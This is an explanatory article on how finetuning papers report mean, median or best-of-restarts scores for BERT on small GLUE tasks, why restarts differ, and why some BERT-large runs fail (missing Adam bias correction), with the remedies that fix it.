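# Mean and best-of-restarts scores for finetuned models, and how the choice affects comparisons of training methods

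## What is a finetuning restart, and which scores can be reported?

Finetuning takes a model pretrained on a very large amount of text and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task or behaviour. Some steps in finetuning are random, so two runs with identical settings can end with clearly different scores. Researchers therefore often repeat the same finetuning several times, and each complete run is called a restart. Restarts differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices.

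Each restart produces a score, but a paper usually reports only one number. Many papers have reported the best score, and others the mean. The choice matters most when comparing training methods, because one method can beat another on the best score but lose on the mean, or the reverse. A training method here means the full recipe being tested, including the optimizer, the regularizer and any extra training stage.

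### BERT-large on RTE

Much of the early evidence concerns BERT, a Google language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its larger version, BERT-large, has 24 layers and 340 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In one small task, RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), the model has to decide whether the first of two short texts implies the second. For example, the first text in one pair is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet", the second is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq", and the correct label is "not entailment".

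Straight after pretraining, BERT has no output for such labels. It has learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Researchers therefore put a new classification layer on top. BERT condenses each input into a vector $C$ of 1,024 numbers, and the new layer computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top}),$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights for each label and $p$ gives the probability of each label. With two labels, $W$ has 2,048 weights. Everything else starts from its pretrained value. Training then adjusts all the weights, old and new, to raise the probability of the correct labels.

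Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* with batches of 16 examples, a learning rate of 0.00002 and three passes (epochs) over the training data. RTE has 2,490 training examples, so one run consists of about 470 small updates. Devlin and colleagues report that replicating one of their results takes an hour or less on a single Google AI processor, so an ordinary research group can run dozens of restarts.

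Zhang, Wu and colleagues note in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) that such a run has three sources of randomness. The seed determines the starting values of the 2,048 new weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal signals (here a tenth) at each update. The pretrained weights, the training examples and the hyperparameters (settings that a researcher picks before training, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs) stay the same across restarts. Some experiments use more than one seed per run. Dodge and colleagues used one seed for the new weights and another for the data order, and ran all 625 combinations of 25 weight seeds and 25 order seeds on RTE.

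### Training, dev and test sets

The labelled data for a task are split into three parts. The training set is used to fit the model's weights. The dev set (also called the validation set) is kept out of training and used to choose between runs or designs. The test set is used only for the final score. The dev and test sets are kept separate because a score that has guided a choice tends to overstate how good the chosen run or design is.

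RTE has 277 dev examples, so each one accounts for 0.36 points of accuracy. If one restart scores a point higher than another, it got about three more examples right.

RTE is one of the nine English language-understanding tasks in GLUE, a collection that Wang, Singh and colleagues published in *GLUE* (2018). GLUE withholds its test labels, so researchers upload their system's predictions for the test examples to a website, which returns a score. The website limits each user to two submissions a day to keep people from fitting their systems to the test set. *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) sampled 100 papers from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and found heavier use of test data in the later year. Half of the 2010 papers tried fewer than four new models on the test data, compared with a quarter of the 2020 papers.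 *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, still lists overfitting through repeated use of dev and test sets as a concern.

Because the test labels are hidden, though, the dev set is the only practical place to compare many restarts. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, compared plain BERT-large with four versions first trained on another task, running 20 restarts of each on the small GLUE tasks. At two submissions a day, getting test scores for all 100 restarts would have taken 50 days. They made most of their comparisons on the dev set and sent only the chosen models to the test server. Devlin and colleagues made one submission for each size of BERT. Wang and colleagues had themselves published dev scores as a reference for later work.

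Zhang and colleagues split the dev sets of the small tasks in half, using one half to choose between runs and the other to test them. This gives a test score for every restart, but on RTE each half has about 139 examples, so a single example changes the score by 0.72 points.

### Six restarts and the scores they give

Suppose a researcher finetunes BERT-large on RTE six times, changing only the seed. The accuracies below are invented.

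| Restart | Dev accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| 2 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 69.4 |
| 5 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| 6 | 70.8 | 68.9 |

Restart 3 is a failed run because, at the end of training, it does no better than always predicting the most frequent label. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) use this definition in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, and other papers call such runs "degenerate" or "diverged". These failures come mostly from optimization problems early in training.

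The researcher can report at least five different numbers from these six runs.

| Score | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single run (here restart 1, dev) | 70.0 | What did this one model score? |
| Mean dev score, with standard deviation | 67.0 ± 7.2 | What will one new run give on average, and how widely do runs scatter? |
| Median dev score | 69.5 | What score does a new run have an even chance of beating? |
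| Best dev score | 71.8 | How high did any of these six runs get on the dev set? |
| Selected-run test score | 69.4 | How well does the run with the best dev score do on new examples? |

Five of the six restarts score above the mean because the failed run, restart 3, lowers it. Without restart 3, the mean would be 69.9 and the standard deviation 1.5. The failure barely changes the median. Whether to leave out failed runs depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who finetunes one model for use will see the failure on the dev set and start again, so 69.9 describes fairly well the score they end up with after an extra run. A comparison of training methods may be partly about reliability, and omitting failed runs from the mean without reporting them would hide differences in how reliable the methods are.

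The standard deviation here is the usual sample formula,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2},$$

with $n = 6$ scores $x_i$ and mean $\bar{x}$. It describes the scatter of single runs. The uncertainty of the mean itself is smaller, $s/\sqrt{n}$ or about 2.9 points in this case, and since both can follow a ± sign, a paper needs to state which one it prints.

Restarts can behave differently even when the standard deviation of their scores is small. Mosbach and colleagues separate the variance of the total score from the variance on each example. If two restarts both score 70% on the dev set but make their mistakes on entirely different examples, the standard deviation of their scores is zero, even though they disagree on 60% of the set.

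The best dev score needs the most care, because a restart can come first either by being a better model or by happening to suit these particular 277 examples. The effect of the examples can be large. A model that is right 70% of the time in the long run will score, on random sets of 277 examples, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Choosing the restart with the highest dev score partly selects for this luck, which does not carry over to new data. In the invented table, the six restarts' scores fall by 0.8 points on average between dev and test, while the score of restart 4, which was highest on dev, falls by 2.4.

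The selected-run test score does not have that upward bias, because the test set played no part in choosing the run. Restart 1 has the highest test accuracy, 70.2, but a researcher who reported it for that reason would be using the test set as a second dev set. This problem rarely arises on GLUE, where the researcher would normally submit only restart 4 and never see the other restarts' test scores.

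The best dev score and the selected-run test score both depend on the restart budget, which is the number of restarts the reported run was chosen from. They also depend on which seeds the researcher drew, so six new seeds would give a different winner with a different score. The expected best of n, here with n = 6, is the average of the best score over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so it describes the procedure rather than one outcome of it, as the best dev score does.

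A single paper may report several of these numbers. For BERT-large on MRPC, another GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues give 89.3 in one table and 87.8 in another. The first is the test F1 of a run they selected on the dev set, and the second is dev accuracy averaged over five restarts. The 1.5-point gap is not meaningful, because the metric, the data and the way of summarizing the runs all differ.

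### What restarts are easily confused with

*Choosing a checkpoint within a run.* A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Many researchers score the model on the dev set several times during a run and keep the best checkpoint. Dodge and colleagues compared checking once at the end, after each epoch, and ten times per epoch. More checks gave higher expected dev scores and less variation. With ten checks per epoch, a three-epoch run has 30 checkpoints, so the best dev score from six restarts is the highest of 180 scores. Van der Goot points out that, unlike other tuning, researchers choose a checkpoint anew in every run, which makes the dev set part of training and dev scores too optimistic. Mosbach and colleagues instead use accuracy at the end of training to judge whether a run failed.

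The term "early stopping" is also confusing because it has two meanings. It usually means ending a single run when it stops improving, but Dodge and colleagues use it to mean abandoning the least promising of many restarts partway through.

Devlin and colleagues recommend searching over two batch sizes, three learning rates and two to four epochs, which makes 18 combinations. Choosing a combination changes the training method, and anyone who repeats the work can copy the chosen values, whereas choosing among restarts leaves the method unchanged. Researchers often do both. For their GLUE results, Devlin and colleagues used the dev set to choose among four learning rates and, for BERT-large, among several restarts as well. If a researcher tries each learning rate with a single seed, one rate may score highest because of the seed.

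"Best of n" can also mean taking the best of several answers from one finished model. A model that writes text can give different answers to the same prompt because the software draws each next word at random. But the finetuning happened only once and the weights are the same for every answer, so a high best-of-n score of this kind doesn't show how well a second finetuning run would have done.

### The small GLUE tasks

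Most of the early evidence on restarts comes from four small GLUE tasks: RTE, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA. The much larger SST-2 often serves as a contrast. The sizes below come from *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, the description that accompanies the data on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues give about 7,000 training examples for STS-B, but the files contain 5,749. The majority baseline is the score for always predicting the most frequent label. All scores are on a scale where 100 is perfect.

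| Task | What the model judges | Training | Dev | Test | Metric | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | accuracy | 53 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | accuracy, F1 | 68, 81 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are in meaning | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 0 |
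| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation | 0 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | accuracy | 51 |

F1 combines precision $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.81. Some papers report accuracy on MRPC, some F1, and some the average of the two, for which the baseline is 0.75. Mosbach and colleagues name F1 as their metric but list a baseline of 0.75, the figure for the average. Using 0.75 as the F1 threshold for failed runs would miss a run that always answers "yes".

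The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1 and accounts for unequal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so uninformed guessing scores 0. STS-B uses similarity ratings instead of labels, and its scores measure how well the predicted ratings correlate with the human ones. A model that gives every pair the same rating scores 0.

WNLI is smaller than any of these, with 635 training examples, but it is not part of the evidence. Some of its dev sentences also occur in the training set with the opposite label. Devlin and colleagues and Phang and colleagues both submitted the most frequent label for every example and did not try to beat this baseline.

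Because the baselines differ, a failed run lowers the mean more on some tasks than on others. On RTE, a failed run scores about 53 and a good run scores 70, so one failure among six restarts lowers the mean by about 3 points. On CoLA, a failed run scores 0 and a good run scores about 60, so one failure in six lowers the mean by 10 points.

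## Why did finetuning papers report the best of several restarts?

Researchers were already reporting their best run before BERT. Devlin and colleagues did the same in 2018 because finetuning BERT-large sometimes went wrong on small datasets, they explained. That justifies a few restarts, but Phang and colleagues soon ran 20 and even 100 before picking one, so there were probably other motives too.

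### Before BERT

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) wrote in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* that deep learning researchers usually trained a new design several times, often with different hyperparameters, and reported the test score of the run with the highest dev score. Papers called this score "best single model", or just "single model", which readers could easily take to mean that there had been only one run.

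Their clearest examples come from reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a text. More than ten papers had published results on the Children's Book Test, in which the model fills in a word missing from a story. None used a statistical test or a confidence interval (a range showing how uncertain a score is), and most gave only the best model's score without giving the number of runs. Four papers at ICLR 2017, a major deep-learning conference, reported results on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. None gave a mean or any other summary of several runs.

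To see how common this was, Bajgar and colleagues searched the text of all 194 papers accepted at ICLR 2017, of which 180, by their rough count, had an experimental part. Only 11 papers contained the words "confidence interval", and another 11 contained a term connected with hypothesis testing, such as "p-value" or "t-test". Some of these 22 papers (11% of the total) may have mentioned a term without using the method. The search didn't include "mean" or "standard deviation", so it would have missed papers that reported these without a formal test. The survey therefore measures how rarely researchers used formal statistics, but not how many reported only their best run. The evidence for that comes from the reading-comprehension papers.

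### BERT and STILTs

Devlin and colleagues ran "several random restarts" of BERT-large on GLUE and selected the best model on the dev set. They did this only for BERT-large, and Mosbach and colleagues later confirmed that the smaller BERT-base did not have the same instability. So for BERT, choosing among restarts seems to have begun as a fix for unstable finetuning.

Devlin and colleagues don't say how many restarts they meant by "several". *BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2019) gives the number as 10 models for each of eight tasks, or 80 in total. That would include the tasks with large datasets, although Devlin and colleagues said the problem occurred on small ones.

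A month after BERT, Phang and colleagues published STILTs, their method of training a model on another task before finetuning it on the target task. They reported the best dev score from 20 restarts on each small GLUE task. Before submitting to the GLUE test server, they ran another 80 restarts on each of these tasks and chose the best of all 100. They then compared their test scores with BERT's published scores, which used the best of 10 restarts, if Clark and colleagues have the number right.

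Phang and colleagues were more open about this than most of the earlier papers. They stated both restart budgets and plotted the dev scores of all 20 restarts with the mean and standard deviation, so readers could see how much better the best run scored than the rest.

### Papers that reported medians

Papers on several of the best-known models that followed BERT reported median dev scores instead. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), which pretrained a BERT-like model for longer on more text, reported medians over five seeds. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a version of BERT whose layers share their weights, also used the median of five runs and cited *RoBERTa* for the practice. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), which used a different pretraining task, reported medians of 10 runs. *ELECTRA* (2020), whose model learns by spotting replaced words, did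 the same because accuracy on small datasets can vary substantially with the seed.

Clark and colleagues reported median dev scores over at least 20 runs, which they called essential because results varied so much. Their test scores, however, came from the run that did best on the dev set. Most of the other papers also summarized several runs for their dev scores but took their test scores from the best dev run.

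| Work | GLUE dev scores | GLUE test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Devlin and colleagues (BERT) | mean of 5, when comparing model sizes | best on dev of "several" (BERT-large) |
| Phang and colleagues (STILTs) | best of 20 on small tasks | best on dev of 100 on small tasks |
| Clark and colleagues (BAM) | median of at least 20 | best on dev of 20 |
| Yang and colleagues (XLNet) | median of 10 | ensembles |
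| Liu and colleagues (RoBERTa) | median of 5 | ensembles of 5 to 7 models |
| Lan and colleagues (ALBERT) | median of 5 | ensembles of models chosen on dev |
| *ELECTRA* | median of 10 | ensembles of the best 10 of 30, and separately the best on dev of 10 |

An ensemble combines the predictions of several finetuned models and usually scores higher than any one of them. ELECTRA's developers used ensembles and other leaderboard tricks, such as first training on a related task, but warned that these make scientific comparisons harder. They therefore also submitted single models chosen from 10 restarts. On the eight tasks in both sets of results, the version with all the tricks averages 90.0 and the single models average 88.6.

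The medians also reflect some selection, because Liu et al. and Lan et al. both used the dev set to decide when to stop each run.

### Tables that mixed best scores and medians

Researchers often copied scores for older models from earlier papers and could lose track of how those scores were calculated. One set of dev scores for BERT-large, including 70.4 on RTE and 60.6 on CoLA, appears in several papers. Yang and colleagues and *ELECTRA* correctly credit it to Clark and colleagues, who calculated the scores as medians, but Liu and colleagues credit it to Devlin and colleagues. All eight scores match Clark's medians, while the MRPC and SST-2 scores differ from the dev means that Devlin and colleagues published. Anyone who followed the wrong credit could conclude that the scores came from selected runs. Liu and colleagues' comparison was still reasonable, because they compared these scores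 with their own medians.

Dodge and colleagues then put the same BERT scores from Liu and colleagues in a table with several other kinds of score. On the small tasks, Dodge and colleagues' own BERT scores were the best of 625 runs. Some of the table's dev scores are below, with added notes on how each was calculated.

| Model and source | MRPC | RTE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Dodge and colleagues | 91.4 | 77.3 | best of 625 |
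| BERT, Phang and colleagues | 90.7 | 70.0 | best of 20 |
| BERT, Clark and colleagues | 88.0 | 70.4 | median of at least 20 |
| RoBERTa, Liu and colleagues | 90.9 | 86.6 | median of 5 |
| ALBERT, Lan and colleagues | 90.9 | 89.2 | median of 5 |

Dodge and colleagues wanted to show that comparing published scores can mislead. They compared BERT's highest MRPC score from 625 runs with the median scores of two newer models from five runs each. BERT scored half a point higher, but they noted that the newer models would probably also improve with more restarts. Their table doesn't label the newer models' scores as medians.

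The MRPC column also mixes metrics. The first two scores average accuracy and F1, but Clark's score is accuracy alone, and the RoBERTa and ALBERT scores appear to be too. Phang and colleagues' results for BERT had an accuracy of 89.0 and an average of 90.7. That 1.7-point difference would be more than enough to explain BERT's half-point lead.

On RTE, Phang's best score from 20 restarts is slightly lower than Clark's median. The two groups finetuned BERT-large with somewhat different settings, which seems to have affected these scores at least as much as the choice between best and median.

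The label "best of" can be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues mark a row for BERT-large "Best of 3", which refers to three versions of BERT with different pretraining rather than three restarts. This makes the comparison harder for their own model, XLNet.

### Reasons for reporting the best run

The BERT and STILTs papers say they used several restarts because some runs failed. Phang and colleagues wrote that BERT-large may need several restarts "to obtain a usable model". When they cut the SST-2 training set to 5,000 examples, five of their 20 BERT runs ended close to random guessing. But if a quarter of runs fail, the chance that three restarts all fail is only $(1/4)^3$, or about 1.6%, so three or four restarts would nearly always produce a working model. A researcher could also drop the failed runs, say so, and average the others. Failed runs became an even weaker reason to report the best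 score once Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to optimization problems and largely removed them by changing the training settings.

The only reason Bajgar and colleagues considered sound was that people who use a model often train several and keep the one with the best dev score, so a mean would include models that nobody would use. This can justify reporting the best of several restarts only if the paper states how many were run and users could run that many. Most of the reading-comprehension papers didn't state the number. Devlin and colleagues gave a different reason for their restarts.

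The limit on test submissions probably mattered too. A group with 10 finished restarts and a server that accepts two submissions a day has to choose which runs to submit, and the one with the best dev score is the obvious choice. The BERT paper offers some support for this explanation. Devlin and colleagues averaged the test scores of five restarts on CoNLL-2003, a task of finding names in news text, where the test labels were available. On GLUE they made one submission for each model size.

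However, the submission limit can't explain why a paper would report only the best *dev* score, because researchers have the dev labels and can score every restart themselves. Clark and colleagues did this to compute their median dev scores, and told readers to take their test scores "with a grain of salt" because each came from a single run.

Bajgar and colleagues suggest that competition may also have led researchers to publish their best results, because the field focused heavily on benchmark scores and reviewers seemed to favour high scores without asking for sound statistics. Researchers are unlikely to give this as their reason in a paper, so the evidence is indirect. Bajgar and colleagues trained one reading-comprehension model 370 times with the same hyperparameters, and the middle half of its test accuracies covered a range of 1.2 points. When they ranked the published results on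 that task, the median gap between one result and the next was 1.15 points. A lucky run could therefore move a model up a place, which gave researchers an incentive to report it. The GLUE test entries also fit this explanation, because several groups that reported medians on the dev set sent ensembles to the leaderboard.

Bajgar and colleagues mention another possible motive, which is that researchers may prefer to spend their computing time on improving the model. That can explain why someone would run a model only once, but it is a poor explanation for reporting the best of 20 restarts, because calculating the mean of those 20 requires no further training.

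Researchers also tend to report the kind of score earlier papers used. According to Bajgar and colleagues, the first paper on a task chooses a measure and later ones usually follow, since a different choice might suggest that the new model does badly on the old measure. Clark and colleagues say they followed BERT's procedure for their test submission, and their paper, *ELECTRA*, includes a best-of-10 result because that was "the setting BERT used". Following earlier papers helps explain why researchers kept reporting the best run, but not why they started. The median spread the same way when Lan and colleagues adopted it from Liu and colleagues.

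## Why do restarts of the same finetuning differ?

On tasks with little training data, some BERT-large runs fail early and never recover, mostly because the optimizer's first updates are too large. The runs that succeed still end with different weights and make different mistakes. A dev set of a few hundred examples also adds noise, so even equally good models can score differently.

### The two-seed experiment

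Dodge and colleagues also tested whether the new layer's starting weights or the order of the training examples matters more. They repeated their 25-by-25 experiment on MRPC and CoLA and ran a 15-by-15 version on SST-2, bringing the total to 2,100 runs. The table gives the standard deviation of the dev scores in points, and the last two rows are averaged over seeds.

| Runs compared | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
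|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Same starting weights, different data orders | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Same data order, different starting weights | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

The starting weights and the data order contribute about equally to the spread in scores, but fixing either one barely narrows it. On RTE, fixing the starting weights removes about 9% of the variance, and fixing the data order removes about 6%. The other 85% or so depends on how the two combine and on any other randomness in the run, so starting weights that do well with one data order may do badly with another.

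Dodge and colleagues also found that some seeds were better than others on average. On all four tasks, the best and worst starting weights differed significantly, as did the best and worst data orders. This test exaggerates the evidence, because they picked the two extremes out of 25 seeds (15 on SST-2) before comparing them. With a standard correction for the number of possible pairs, only two of the eight differences remain significant: starting weights on MRPC and data order on SST-2. One set of starting weights came first on both RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST-2, which is better evidence that some starting weights really are good.

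On MRPC and RTE, the scores have two peaks, one for the successful runs and one near the majority baseline for the failed runs. The worst seeds had many more runs in the lower peak. Failures alone could produce a spread as large as the one on RTE. If one run in five scored 53 and the rest scored exactly 70, the standard deviation would be 6.8.

### How small differences grow

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, also found that different sources of randomness had similar effects, in their case on a small image classifier trained from scratch. They varied one source at a time, over 100 runs each: the starting weights, the data order, the random alterations to the images, or only the rounding in the graphics processor's software. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points for every source, and 0.26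 when they varied everything at once.

They then fixed all of these and changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could store. This produced roughly as much variation as any other source did. Training amplifies small differences, so the size of the initial difference hardly matters.

A pretrained model is less sensitive to small changes during training than an untrained one, but they can still affect where it ends up. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly altered the copy's weights and trained both versions with identical random choices. They then checked whether the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rose along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. A rise means the two runs reached separate solutions. Pretrained networks withstood much larger alterations than untrained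 ones. When the researchers finetuned BERT on five GLUE tasks, earlier alterations consistently led to larger rises.

More pretraining didn't always make finetuning more stable. On RTE and on QNLI, a larger GLUE task, the fully pretrained BERT was the least stable of three versions saved during pretraining. However, this experiment measured stability by how far apart the solutions were, and solutions that are far apart can have the same accuracy.

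Sources of randomness interact, so testing one at a single fixed setting of the others can give misleading results. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, attribute contradictory findings in earlier work to this problem. They varied each source under many settings of the others and averaged the results, using 1,000 finetuning runs per source. Dodge and colleagues avoid the same problem for their two seeds by using a crossed design.

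### Why some runs fail

Most BERT finetuning uses the Adam optimizer. At each update $t$, Adam calculates the gradient $g_t$, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It keeps one running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

It then changes each weight by the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ (the full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero). The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

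Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. After one update, $m_1$ is a tenth of the gradient and $v_1$ is a thousandth of its square. The original Adam corrects for this by dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, a step called bias correction. Devlin and colleagues left it out of their version, and several widely used software libraries copied them. Since $v_t$ takes much longer to catch up than $m_t$, the uncorrected updates are too large by a factor of

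$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

| Update | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 12 (the peak) | 6.6 |
| 47 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 470 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 1.01 |

A three-epoch run on RTE has about 470 updates, so every one is at least 1.6 times too large. The same recipe on SST-2 has about 12,600 updates, and the error nearly disappears within the first third.

BERT's recipe does include a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero over the first 10% of updates. On RTE the warm-up ends at update 47, when the factor is still 4.6. The learning rate therefore peaks at the equivalent of about 0.00009 instead of the intended 0.00002.

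Zhang and colleagues finetuned BERT-large with and without bias correction, using 50 seeds on each of the four small GLUE tasks. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. Bias correction greatly reduced the spread on all four tasks. The uncorrected runs also had a higher average loss on the training data, so they were failing to learn the task rather than overfitting.

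Mosbach and colleagues found that in ten failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed near $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half. They also compared the gradients in one failed run and one successful run. In the successful run, the gradients were small for about 70 updates and then grew. In the failed run, only the top layers had sizeable gradients, while those in the lower layers nearly vanished. The top layers kept changing, but the lower layers hardly changed, so they didn't adapt to the task.

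These findings suggest that large early updates push the model into a region where the lower layers receive almost no gradient, and that it stays there. The evidence that large early updates contribute to failures is strong, because restoring bias correction prevents most failures. It is less clear that vanishing gradients are a cause. They also appeared in failed runs of RoBERTa and ALBERT, but they may be a result of the failure.

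### Two earlier explanations

Researchers had blamed failed runs on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Mosbach and colleagues tested this on three failed and three successful RTE runs by measuring how well the finetuned models could still fill in missing words, BERT's original task. The failed models had become much worse at it, but restoring the pretrained weights in roughly the top 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the skill. The successful models had also forgotten a little in the same layers.

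The failed models also hadn't learned the new task, so learning it can't have made them forget the old one. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failed optimization caused the forgetting. Six runs is a small sample, but later results are consistent with this conclusion. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) tested two methods that keep the weights close to their pretrained values to limit forgetting. On RTE, both gave a larger standard deviation than ordinary finetuning with bias correction.

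The other common explanation was that small datasets make finetuning unstable. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues cut the CoLA, MRPC and QNLI training sets to 1,000 examples and ran 25 seeds on each. With three epochs of training, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many updates as on the full datasets, only one run failed on CoLA and none on the other two tasks.

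They repeated the test on SciTail, a set of science questions with about 23,600 training examples.

| SciTail training | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All examples, 3 epochs | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 epochs | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 examples, 71 epochs | 87.5 | 0.9 |

Training on fewer examples lowered accuracy, but the instability came from making too few updates. The missing bias correction helps explain why, because it makes early updates too large. Three epochs on 1,000 examples take about 190 updates, so the warm-up ends at update 19, when updates are 6.3 times too large. With about 1,600 updates, as many as training on full CoLA takes, the warm-up ends at update 160, when they are 2.6 times too large.

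### Remedies

Mosbach and colleagues recommend bias correction, a small learning rate and, on small datasets, 20 epochs instead of three. On RTE, 20 epochs is about 3,100 updates. Bias correction made less difference for RoBERTa, probably because its usual $\beta_2$ is 0.98. With that setting, omitting bias correction makes the updates at the end of an RTE warm-up only 1.3 times too large.

Zhang and colleagues also tried resetting some of BERT's top layers to random weights before finetuning. They reasoned that these layers are too specialized for the pretraining task to be a good starting point. The table shows mean test scores and standard deviations over 20 seeds. All runs used bias correction.

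| Training | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 epochs | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 63.0 ± 1.5 |
| Longer | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 90.5 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 1.7 |
| New top layers, 3 epochs | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 89.4 ± 0.2 | 63.9 ± 1.9 |
| New top layers, longer | 73.1 ± 1.3 | 91.0 ± 0.4 | 89.9 ± 0.1 | 61.9 ± 2.3 |

Reinitializing the top layers raised the mean on all four tasks with three epochs of training and reduced the spread on all but CoLA. Longer training helped on RTE and STS-B, but not on MRPC or CoLA. The remedies are partly interchangeable, since long enough training makes up for missing bias correction.

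Two other studies support replacing the top layers. In *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2021) found that small random disturbances added to the signals inside BERT faded quickly in the lower layers but had erratic effects in the upper ones. Of the four stabilizing methods Du and Nguyen compared, only replacing the top layers consistently beat ordinary finetuning on all their measures of stability.

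Bias correction may not itself be essential. Laing and Orvieto (2025), in *Simplifying Adam*, argue that it merely acts as a hidden learning-rate schedule. With a warm-up and a well-chosen learning rate, a small language model they trained from scratch did equally well with or without the correction. At Adam's usual settings, though, leaving it out made the result more sensitive to the learning rate. They didn't test finetuning, but their account fits the BERT results, where a smaller learning rate and longer training also prevented failures. The size of the early updates seems to be what matters, and bias correction is one simple way to limit it.

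### The spread among successful runs

Restarts can differ even when none of them fail. Mosbach and colleagues compared 450 RTE models trained with various seeds and settings, and found that models with almost the same training loss could have noticeably different dev accuracy. They attributed this to differences in generalization, meaning how well a model handles examples it hasn't trained on. But they measured accuracy on only 277 examples, so some of the difference must be chance.

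Suppose a share $\varepsilon_i$ of restarts gets example $i$ wrong, and let $e_i$ be 1 when a particular restart gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Over many restarts, the variance of accuracy on $n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j).$$

The first sum comes from examples that flip between right and wrong independently. These flips largely cancel out on a bigger evaluation set. The second sum is positive when a restart that gets one example wrong tends to get others wrong too. This happens when some restarts really are worse, and a bigger set doesn't remove that difference.

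*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) used this distinction to estimate how much restarts differ in real quality, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Jordan finetuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

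About 7% of the variance in BERT-base's scores is real, compared with 86% for BERT-large. BERT-large's scores spanned more than 15 points, so some of its runs probably failed or nearly failed. The BERT-base result is probably a better guide to how runs vary without failures, though it comes from a smaller model.

Jordan also derived a way to predict the chance part for tasks with two labels. It assumes that if, say, 70% of restarts answer "yes" to a group of examples, "yes" is correct for 70% of them. If a share $q$ of restarts answers "yes", the average error rate is then $2q(1-q)$, while the variance on each example is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. When restarts don't differ in real quality, the variance of their accuracy is therefore about

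$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}.$$

For RTE, with an error rate of 30% and 277 examples, this gives a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

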